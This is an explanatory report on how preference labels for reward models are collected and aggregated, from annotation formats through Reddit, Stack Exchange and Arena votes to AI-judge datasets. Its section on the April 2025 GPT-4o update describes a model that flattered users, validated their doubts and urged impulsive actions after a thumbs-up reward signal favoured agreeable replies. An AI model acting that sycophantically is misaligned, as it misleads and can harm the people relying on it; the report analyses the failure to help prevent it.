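PRISM participants also rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice, a more direct measure that the 11.4% figure doesn't use. These ratings may overstate the influence of values, because answers bunched towards the top of the scale and a slider labelled with a reason may prompt people to say that it mattered. The true influence plausibly lies between what people mention unprompted and what they agree to when asked.

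The survey that participants took beforehand does support Yao and colleagues' conclusion. People rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with a very wide spread. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89.

Alternatively, people may have rarely mentioned values because the replies gave them little reason to. Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's replies differed too little in values for models to learn from them, so even the pairs with the largest gaps may not have differed noticeably to a reader. Community Alignment would allow a fairer test, because its replies were made to differ and many annotators explained the choice itself. If those explanations still rarely mentioned values, the case against reading preferences as values would be much stronger.

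For now, the labels in both datasets directly record which reply a person liked, but they are only proxies for that person's values. A developer can use the Brazilian labels more or less as they are to build a chatbot that people in Brazil enjoy using, but needs further evidence to claim that the chatbot shares Brazilian values.

### Asking for the values themselves

Even a person's own answer to a question may not reveal the values behind it. Yao and colleagues asked people whether neighbours should press each other to set their air conditioning to 25 °C during a heatwave. Two participants in Singapore gave nearly the same answer, that it should be a personal choice, but one put educating people with facts first among their values, followed by using resources responsibly, while the other put freedom to choose first.

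These answers come from Re3Culture, a dataset that Yao and colleagues built to record values explicitly. Its 924 participants, from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, selected the values relevant to each question, ranked them and then wrote an answer based on the ranking. An AI judge rated 95.3% of the answers consistent with the chosen values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure was still 84.5%, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the exact order. Some consistency was also almost inevitable, because participants wrote each answer straight after ranking the values.

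A general questionnaire is a poor substitute for asking people about specific situations. Participants also completed a standard survey of their values, but their answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a specific situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nationality is a poor substitute too, because the differences between demographic groups within a culture were nearly as large as those between cultures.

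Participants answered each question twice, once with their own view and once with what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical. The personal answers could serve as a poll or, with a suitable sample and a developer's consent, as votes. The community answers are evidence about shared expectations, though Yao and colleagues warn that these answers may repeat stereotypes or lag behind what people now think. Most preference datasets don't specify which kind of answer annotators should give, so an annotator who privately disagrees with the local norm has to guess.

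## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and finer labels

Annotators also need a way to record their judgement. They might click on the better response, score each one or mark the faulty sentences, and each format keeps different information. Take the Everest question again, and add a Response C that gives the right temperature and explains it clearly in three sentences:

| Format | Possible answer | What it leaves out |
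|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A beats B | How much better A is, and whether either is any good |
| Graded comparison | A is much better than B | Whether either is any good |
| Ranking | C, then A, then B | The size of each gap, and whether any is good |
| Absolute rating | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 2 | Differences too small for the scale |
| Ratings on separate axes | A: correctness 5, clarity 4. B: correctness 1, clarity 5 | How much each axis counts, and where the error is |
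| Labels on sentences or steps | B's sentence giving 85 °C is false | The overall verdict |

A team can simplify detailed labels later but can't recover details it never collected. For example, Anthropic's annotators used an eight-point scale for HH-RLHF, but according to Lambert, the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

Ranking four responses together means reading only four responses, while comparing all six pairs separately means reading twelve. But *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats, points out that ranking gets mentally demanding as the list grows, and that few public datasets keep the full rankings. Picking only the best of four, as annotators did for Community Alignment, is easier, but it yields only three pairs and doesn't show how the other three responses rank against each other.

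### Comparing or scoring

Any two scores imply an order, but people don't seem to compare things by scoring each one and checking which number is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) randomly assigned 100 people per task to either compare items or score them. Orders worked out from the scores typically contained more errors than direct comparisons, and scoring typically took longer.

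The same rating scale can give different results depending on whether annotators see one response or two. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that in 58% of 500 comparisons, rating two responses side by side implied a different result from rating each alone. The paper attributes this to annotators focusing on different qualities when they see both responses. An auditor should therefore check whether a dataset's "preferences" were converted from ratings.

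Comparisons don't show how much a choice matters. A response that avoids giving a fatal drug dose gets one win, and so does a birthday poem that rhymes slightly better than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) had five labelers state how much they would pay for the better response in over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted such amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. That suggests the amounts aren't just noise, though training on amounts gives a model an obvious advantage at predicting them, and five people is a small group.

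### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats most directly. Annotators rated both responses from 1 to 5 and marked which they preferred and how strongly, as they did for HelpSteer3. The researchers could therefore train reward models on either kind of label for the same prompts and responses.

The preferences mostly matched the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness scores, partly because annotators gave both in one sitting. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so a five-point scale is too coarse to separate responses that are close in quality.

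The researchers trained one model to predict the helpfulness rating itself, and others on the preferences, with three versions of the Bradley–Terry penalty. The versions differ in how they use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose the model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher:

| Version | How it uses m | Penalty if "slightly better" | Penalty if "much better" | Score on RewardBench |
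|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Ignores it | 0.13 | 0.13 | 91.5 |
| Margin | Subtracts it from the gap in reward | 0.31 | 1.31 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | Multiplies the penalty by it | 0.13 | 0.38 | 92.7 |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and one trained first on ratings and then on scaled preferences scored 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels, and that ratings and scaled preferences complement each other.

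The evidence for the first conclusion is decent, but the gain from combining them is less certain. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so sampling error alone is about half a point or more. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues themselves rejected RewardBench as a test of the best reward models because the top scores had passed 95% and some items gave away the answer through formatting.

A practical advantage of ratings is that a predicted rating has a fixed meaning, so a team can discard every response below "mostly helpful". A Bradley–Terry reward can't be used this way because it can only rank responses to the same prompt.

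### Ties and unusable pairs

NVIDIA barred ties to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators often record ties when they can. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons.

When ties are allowed, annotators can also disagree about whether a difference is big enough to count, rather than about which answer is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

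Annotators can also choose "Neither is valid" when both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. HelpSteer3's guidelines allow this only if both responses score 1 or 2 on helpfulness, and the pair is dropped from the dataset if even one annotator chooses it. This avoids training on nearly random choices between two terrible responses, but it also discards the information that both were terrible, which a rating would have kept.

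### How HelpSteer3 combines its answers

Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. The researchers then did the following:

1. They kept the three answers that agreed most.
2. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2.
3. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.
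4. They left pairs with a result of 0 out of reward-model training, though the released dataset includes them.

| Answers | Three kept | Largest difference | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −1, +1, +3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | −1.67 | −2 |
| −1, +1, +1 | All | 2 | 0.33 | 0, so not used in training |
| −3, −1, +1 | All | 4 | – | Dropped |
| −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

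In the first row, two of the five annotators preferred Response 2, one of them strongly, but the result is a clear preference for Response 1.

Because the scale has no zero, these rules let a pair into training only if all three of the kept answers favour the same response. With three annotators, everyone has to agree, but with five, agreement among three can be enough, as in the last row.

Suppose two responses are equally good and everyone picks "slightly better" at random. Three annotators will all pick the same side in a quarter of these ties, which then get into training with a false winner. With five annotators, at least three always pick the same side, so every tie gets in. In practice the choices aren't entirely random, because the guidelines favour the shorter response in a tie. These ties then train the reward model to prefer short responses.

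The rules also make annotators look more consistent. HelpSteer2-Preference used almost the same rules and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw answers to 0.84 after the first two steps, and to 0.88 after dropping pairs with a final score of zero. About 10% of pairs failed the second step and 22% of the rest scored zero, so roughly three in ten were not used to train the reward model. Discarding these pairs suits questions with a right answer better than matters of taste.

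The strength of an answer may also depend on who hired the annotators. Overall labels peaked near −2 and +2 in the three HelpSteer3 subsets that Scale AI's annotators judged, but near 0 in the multilingual subset, which a company called Translated handled. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale may have trained its annotators to give stronger answers, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training explains the difference, a scaled penalty would give Scale's pairs unjustified extra weight.

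### Written reasons

Written reasons seem to help people more than they help reward models. HelpSteer2-Preference trained some models to write a justification before naming the better response. These scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The training set had only 6,766 pairs, and annotators wrote their reasons fairly freely, so more data or a stricter format might change the result.

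The 2026 survey of feedback formats analysed HelpSteer3 and found that an annotator's binary choice provides most of the information needed to predict the overall preference, while scores and reasons add a little. This result is close to inevitable, because the overall preference is an average of those same annotators' answers. The survey also found that the reasons predict how strong a preference is, but this may be inevitable too, since each reason had to open with a phrase stating the strength.

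Annotators' reasons are more useful for explaining a split vote. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), people compared replies from AI caregivers, and their comments on close pairs showed different priorities.

### Marking faulty sentences

A preference between two long answers gives a reward model very little to go on. If one has a false sentence in its third paragraph and the other wanders off topic, the label doesn't show which fault decided it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative. Workers read a question, some source passages and one answer, and marked three kinds of error:

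- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, in parts of sentences;
- false or unverifiable facts, in whole sentences;
- missing information, in the answer as a whole.

Pairs of workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one. The researchers therefore trained separate reward models on sentences or parts of sentences, plus one for completeness.

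The same workers also compared answers in the usual way. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. Wu and colleagues conclude that finer labels cost no more, but workers compared four answers in the time they took to mark errors in one.

The reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Because the two models had different targets, this gap shows that completeness is easier to predict, not that its labels are better. In the final evaluation, the model trained on finer labels was more complete than the preference-trained one on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. On overall quality, it won on 61 of the 200 test questions (30.5%) and lost on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

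Finer labels don't prevent the copying that OpenAI saw in its summaries. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied a lot from the passages. The reward model for facts often made mistakes on sentences that rephrased a passage heavily, which could also encourage copying.

### Marking steps in a solution

In mathematics, solutions are usually labeled by whether the final answer is correct, which is easy to check. This is a proxy for sound reasoning, because a solution can reach the right answer through mistakes. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset instead has a label for each step. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labelers marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise.

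One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Suppose a model writes:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. So 5x = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 7.

The first two steps are positive. The third is negative because 2 × 7 is 14. The fourth has no label because, for most of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step. A label on the final answer would record only that 7 is wrong. Stopping early saves effort, and Lightman and colleagues argue that labeling up to the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, since a labeler without an answer key has to look for that mistake in either case.

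The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. New labelers first had to match the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model scored highly, and they estimate that this made each label 2.6 times as useful. As a result, only 14% of the solutions are correct, so the dataset is a poor measure of how often the model made mistakes.

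The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution to 72.9% of 234 recent exam questions, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets. In a smaller experiment that removed this difference, step labels still gave better results, but they came from a large reward model instead of people.

Even step labels measure more than correctness. Under PRM800K's instructions, labellers mark a correct step as negative if it is hard to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels to other subjects with synthetic data, has the same rule. The rule makes labelling practical, but the reward model may learn to penalize clever shortcuts.

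Step labels also work less well where it is unclear what counts as progress. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of systems that search for information. Its labels matched a stronger model's well for final answers (kappa 0.82), but hardly better than chance for intermediate reasoning (0.12).

### Matching the format to the task

A binary choice is enough when one response is clearly better, since most annotators will agree. For closer pairs, a graded scale with a tie option is probably better than a forced choice, because it separates weak preferences from strong ones.

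For subjective tasks, designers should keep every annotator's answer and ask each annotator what they were judging. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote a criterion first and then marked which response met it better, or a tie. The dataset stores the criterion with the choice, so the same pair can have different winners under different criteria. Jin and colleagues still discarded 15% of the remaining examples because the labels conflicted.

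For factual tasks, a comparison can only identify the less wrong response, so a separate correctness rating is worth the extra time. Long answers and multi-step solutions are worth labeling by sentence or step if the designers can define an error precisely. Wu and colleagues warn that each new task needs its own error types, which take work to design.

Finding out late that a format doesn't work is expensive. Lambert prices a smaller contract with a labelling company at about $500,000, with weekly batches over six weeks, and expects teams to throw out more of the early batches. A team can avoid some of that waste by labelling a few dozen pairs itself in two or three formats before it signs.

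## Votes and user reactions used as labels

Preference labels can cost half a million dollars to collect, but people already react to answers for free. Forum readers vote on comments, and chatbot users click thumbs up or down or complain in their next message. Researchers have turned all of these reactions into preference labels, sometimes millions of them, whereas HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 comparisons. But most of these readers and users weren't judging what the labels are supposed to measure.

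### Reddit votes and the timing rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Its Hugging Face page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), says each label is meant to reflect which comment is more helpful.

A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1. Simply choosing the comment with the higher score would favour early comments, because they have had longer to collect votes. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose 900 people read a comment from the first hour and 300 read one from the fifth, and nobody downvotes either:

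| Upvotes for the early comment | Upvotes for the late comment | Scores | What SHP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of 900 readers | 10% of 300 readers | 46 and 31 | Leaves the pair out |
| 10% of 900 readers | 5% of 300 readers | 91 and 16 | Leaves the pair out |
| 5% of 900 readers | 20% of 300 readers | 46 and 61 | Marks the late comment as preferred |

In the first row, the early comment is ahead only because more people saw it. In the second row, readers really did like it more. The scores and times can't distinguish these cases, so the rule discards both. In the third row, the late comment won despite having fewer readers, so extra time can't explain its lead. (One line of the dataset's page has the rule backwards, with the winner written first, but the introduction and the field for the time gap both confirm that the winner is the later comment.)

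Under this rule, the first comment on a post can only be the rejected one in a pair, however good it is. The rule also depends on later comments having fewer readers, which isn't always true. Reddit usually shows popular comments near the top, so a late comment that gets a few quick votes may soon have more readers than an older one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn of herding. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the label may differ from what people would have chosen independently.

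The timing rule also doesn't correct for why people vote. They may upvote a comment because it is funny, because they agree with it, or because it suits the forum's taste. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing forums that value helpful answers with some objective basis, and by requiring every comment to have a score of at least 2. Even so, their own example includes an odd comment. Someone wants to break ten pounds of raspberries down into individual seeds, and one reply suggests an enzyme while the other explains that raspberry stains on a dress fade within weeks.

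The mix of forums also matters. About a quarter of the pairs come from two cooking forums, and another 11% come from Change My View, where people argue against the poster's opinion. The forum for questions about fictional worlds has more than twice as many pairs as the one for science. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual and that most comments don't cite a source.

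Taste and subject matter also vary between forums. A model trained on all 18 forums correctly predicted 72% to 73% of held-out labels, but its accuracy on individual forums ranged from 65% to 80%. The researchers advise against training on cooking questions and testing on questions about cars.

SHP keeps both scores, which lets users separate narrow wins from clear ones. A win by 61 to 46 is much weaker evidence than one by 600 to 4, though the binary label is the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest keeping only pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score. *VPO* (2024) instead calculates a target probability from the two scores, so a close vote has less influence on training.

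### Stack Exchange votes

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, mostly on technical and academic subjects. Anthropic used its votes before it collected HH-RLHF. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made 5.8 million pairs by scoring each answer like this:

1. Take log₂(1 + upvotes) and round it to the nearest whole number.
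2. Add 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.
3. If the votes are negative, make the score −1.
4. Pick two answers to the same question with different scores, and mark the higher one as better.

An answer with 3 upvotes gets 2 points and one with 15 gets 4. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both get 7, so they never form a pair. Logarithmic scoring therefore removes small differences between popular answers, which are probably mostly luck and timing. But it doesn't correct for how long each answer had been up.

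The acceptance bonus is the closest thing here to a direct judgement, because the person who asked can often test whether the answer works. But it adds only one point, about the same as doubling the upvotes.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, compared votes from three sites by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. They also tested ArmoRM, an existing open reward model. The figures are percentages of pairs in which the model picked the right response, with 50% for guessing:

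| Training data | Arena users' choices | Questions with a checkable answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange did best of the three sites on every test. Surprisingly, votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes from the whole network. This suggests the model learned something fairly general about good answers. However, the result is hard to reconcile with the poor transfer between Reddit forums that Ethayarajh and colleagues warn about. Stack Exchange's stricter norms may help, since jokes are less likely to get the most votes there.

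Votes can also leave large gaps in what a reward model learns. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes gave AI-written answers based on relevant evidence lower scores than irrelevant answers taken from related questions. A likely reason is that nearly everyone who posts an answer is trying to answer the question. Few of the lower-voted answers in the training pairs would then be off-topic, so the model would learn little about relevance.

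### Arena and its unstated criteria

Votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, are direct judgements. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. Lambert notes that visitors can also call a tie.

Arena states no criteria for voting, so a visitor may be judging accuracy, tone, layout or anything else. The votes directly measure what visitors like, but they are only a proxy for accuracy or honesty. A developer who trains on them as a measure of either assumes that visitors noticed the errors.

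Wang and colleagues found signs that style affects these votes. They tested how well reward models trained on Stack Exchange predicted Arena's votes, the ratings from NVIDIA's trained HelpSteer2 annotators, and GPT-4's choices. They then added four measurements to the prediction, comparing the two responses' lengths and their numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. This made little difference for HelpSteer2 but a substantial one for Arena and GPT-4.

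Wang and colleagues suggest that strict quality control may have protected HelpSteer2 from style effects. That is plausible, but the three datasets also used different prompts and responses. Arena's responses come from many models that format text differently, so its voters may have had more stylistic differences to react to.

### Selective testing on Arena

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn its votes into a leaderboard, and companies want to be at the top. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release. In a statement quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and updated its policies.

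Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a broader problem with Arena, which let a few providers test many variants in private and then release only the best. One provider tested 27 variants. The paper covers 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers.

Testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best score can raise that score by luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and the standard error of each score is 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. On an Elo scale, that error makes the variant appear likely to beat an equally good rival 53% of the time. Real variants also differ, so the company learns which habits voters reward.

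LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) argues that the bias disappears quickly as fresh votes arrive. LMArena says its rules on private testing date from March 2024, and promises to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants and to mark which models it has retired. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it also argues that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is good.

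Votes collected after private testing can remove most of the luck from a variant's score. If a variant has 2,000 lucky votes from private testing and gains 18,000 new ones, its error falls from 20 points to about 2. But Arena used to list privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a new model's score could contain nearly all of the luck. New votes also can't remove the advantage gained by picking the variant with the most appealing style. Whether that advantage is a problem depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure, and Arena's voters have no criteria that settle this.

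The critics have an interest too. According to a passage that Willison quotes, the study grew out of submitting their own model, Aya Expanse, which they thought was appearing in too few matches. Cohere, an AI company that published a summary of the study, makes models that compete on Arena. Smith, Ermis and colleagues still say, in a presentation of the study, that evaluation by large numbers of users can provide a valuable signal if done right.

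Even with selective testing, the votes in Arena's data are real people's choices between two answers. However, the data may contain too many answers from the companies that tested most, including variants tuned to win votes, so it's worth checking which models the pairs come from before training on them.

### Thumbs and follow-up messages

Chatbot makers can also collect reactions from ordinary use. The simplest is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response. Because the user rates only one response, a developer has to pair that response with another or use a training method designed for single reactions, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization.

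A thumbs up or thumbs down is a direct judgement of whether the user was satisfied, but a proxy for the quality of the answer. Someone who mistakenly believes that water boils at 85 °C on top of Everest may give a thumbs up to an answer that says so. A thumbs down might mean that the answer was false, that the model rightly refused a request, or that the user didn't like hearing the truth. Most users probably don't vote, and those who do may not be typical.

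Follow-up messages contain more detail. If a user writes "No, I meant in Fahrenheit", the developer knows both that the answer failed and why. *WildFeedback* (2024) builds a preference dataset from such messages in real conversations:

1. A language model looks for messages that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the previous response.
2. It summarizes what the user seems to want.
3. The response that caused the complaint becomes the rejected one.
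4. A language model writes a new response that follows the summary, and this becomes the chosen one.

The user never sees the new response, so nobody has confirmed that they would prefer it. The complaint is real human feedback, but the comparison is a proxy that depends on how a model interprets the complaint. The method could also reward models for giving in to users who are wrong, because a correct answer may become the rejected one if a user insists it is false. A user who is happy with a false answer has no reason to complain, so the method can miss that error.

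### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI learned how badly user reactions can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the model was clearly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April, which took about a day.

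OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

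Invented scores show how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 80% / 20% | Total at 60% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Flattering reply | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

When thumbs ratings count for more, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score, even though the frank reply still leads on the main signal by the same margin as before.

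OpenAI blamed user feedback only in part. It wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing the thumbs signal alone, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

The same kind of feedback also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and their usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. If users like flattery, a model trained on their reactions will also do well when it is tested on user reactions. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar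 problem in 2019, because their labelers also judged the finished models.

OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits are also user behaviour, and people may come back because ChatGPT flatters them.

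### Why use these labels at all

Votes and reactions have advantages over paid labels. They come from people with real problems. HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip medical and legal questions, whereas SHP has about 7,200 pairs from a medical forum and 23,300 from a legal one. Readers of those forums may not recognize good medical or legal advice, however. Voters also have no employer to please and, unlike many of HH-RLHF's workers, no per-task fee that rewards rushing. Reddit users may want to please each other, but they aren't guessing what a research team wants.

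Votes can provide far more labels than anyone could afford to collect through careful annotation. Wang and colleagues trained models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs labelled by votes. When they then trained their largest model on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, it picked the better response on RM-Bench's coding questions 69.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a model trained without the votes. On mathematics the figures were 77.7% and 72.8%. With 800,000 fine-tuning pairs instead of 7,000, the gain on code shrank to about one point, and the score on mathematics fell slightly.

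Votes seem most useful as a first stage of training, before a smaller set of direct judgements. Askell and colleagues used votes this way and found that teaching the model only to separate good answers from bad ones worked better than teaching it the forum's full ranking. After further training on 500 direct comparisons, the model taught the simpler distinction was about five points more accurate. They suspect that a model taught the full ranking has to unlearn part of it, which would make sense if voters and annotators reward somewhat different things.

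More votes don't fix that mismatch. As Wang and colleagues added training pairs, their models kept improving at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and the largest model also improved on questions with a right answer. None showed a clear improvement at predicting what Arena's users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4 would prefer. They conclude that, for matters of taste, better annotation methods would help more than another few million votes.

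## Labels from AI judges and written rubrics

Developers can give an AI judge detailed criteria for a good answer, which Reddit voters don't get, and can afford to have it score millions of responses. The scores are still proxy labels, because no person reads the responses. But a lot of public preference data now comes from AI judges, and merged datasets often include their labels under another name.

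### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, set out to give open-source researchers more preference data than they could afford to buy from human annotators. The process ran like this:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
2. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and each model wrote one answer.
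3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a description of what each score means and had to give its reasons.
4. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

Users of the data then turn the scores into pairs. Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects, and the answer with the higher average won. Here are some invented scores for the Everest question:

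| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A: one correct sentence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response B: four paragraphs, wrong figure | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Response B, if GPT-4 misses the error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Four answers make six pairs, so the dataset could have had 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because many answers tied.

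UltraFeedback's overall scores contained a serious error. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen responses by rating and found that some with the top score of 10 had highly negative critiques. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. The same scores were already in the training data for Zephyr, a popular open chatbot from Hugging Face. Argilla released a new version that ranks answers by the four aspect scores instead. A later cleaned version also drops the prompts from TruthfulQA, because developers often use that test to evaluate finished models. Anyone who plans to use UltraFeedback should check which version they have.

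Even the correct scores probably don't account for safety. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with existing reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's choice 73% and 75% of the time, but a safety score trained on BeaverTails agreed only 45% of the time. That is close to chance, and many of the prompts raise no safety question, so the labels are probably unrelated to safety rather than biased against it. This would make sense, since Cui and colleagues didn't set out to include conversations about safety.

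Nectar, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in November 2023, uses rankings instead of scores. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of about 183,000 prompts, which gives 21 pairs per prompt and about 3.8 million in total. The pairs aren't independent. If GPT-4 wrongly ranks a false answer first, all six pairs that include that answer have the wrong winner. The researchers also found that GPT-4's ranking depended partly on the order in which it saw the responses. They reduced this effect by having it compare the responses two at a time, in random order, before it wrote the ranking.

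### Why four scores can amount to one

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of UltraFeedback's scheme. Apertus is a family of fully open language models from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. For its preference data, 24 models each answered nearly 260,000 prompts, and the open model Qwen3-235B scored 6.2 million answers on UltraFeedback's four aspects.

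The judge rated each aspect in a separate request and could reply only with a digit from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted each digit by the probability the judge gave it, so a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5 makes a score of 4.3. They averaged the scores for the four aspects, then paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. After filtering, they had 245,898 pairs.

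The correlations between the four aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. If four scores are on the same scale and every pair has correlation r, a single number can account for (1 + 3r)/4 of their variation. That is between 88% and 94% here, so four labels per answer contain only a little more information than one.

Part of the reason is the range of models. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters and the largest 675 billion, so many answers are bad in every respect and many others are good in every respect. Some prompts are also harder than others, which lowers all four scores at once. Xu and colleagues removed both effects in a similar dataset with 30 models and the same judge:

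adjusted score = score − average for the prompt − average for the model + overall average

If an answer gets 4.5 for honesty, and the average honesty score is 3.5 for that prompt, 4.0 for that model and 3.2 overall, its adjusted score is 0.2. The answer is therefore slightly more honest than expected from that model on that prompt. The adjustment lowered the correlations from 0.749–0.849 to 0.641–0.748. A single number would still account for roughly three-quarters of the variation.

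The criteria also overlap. Under its instructions, the judge gives the lowest helpfulness score to answers with significant inaccuracies, lowers the truthfulness score for false statements, and reserves the top honesty score mainly for answers that are correct and confident. One wrong boiling point should therefore lower all three scores, and if the judge misses it, all three will be too high. The judge may also let a general impression of an answer affect every score, as people often do, but the correlations can't show whether this happens.

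Separate scores for helpfulness and harm let developers choose how to weigh them, but that choice matters much less when the scores nearly always move together. Apertus forms its pairs in a way that makes conflicts between them even rarer. The chosen answers average 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13, and three small models wrote 73% of the rejected answers. In most pairs, a strong model's answer beats a weak model's on every score.

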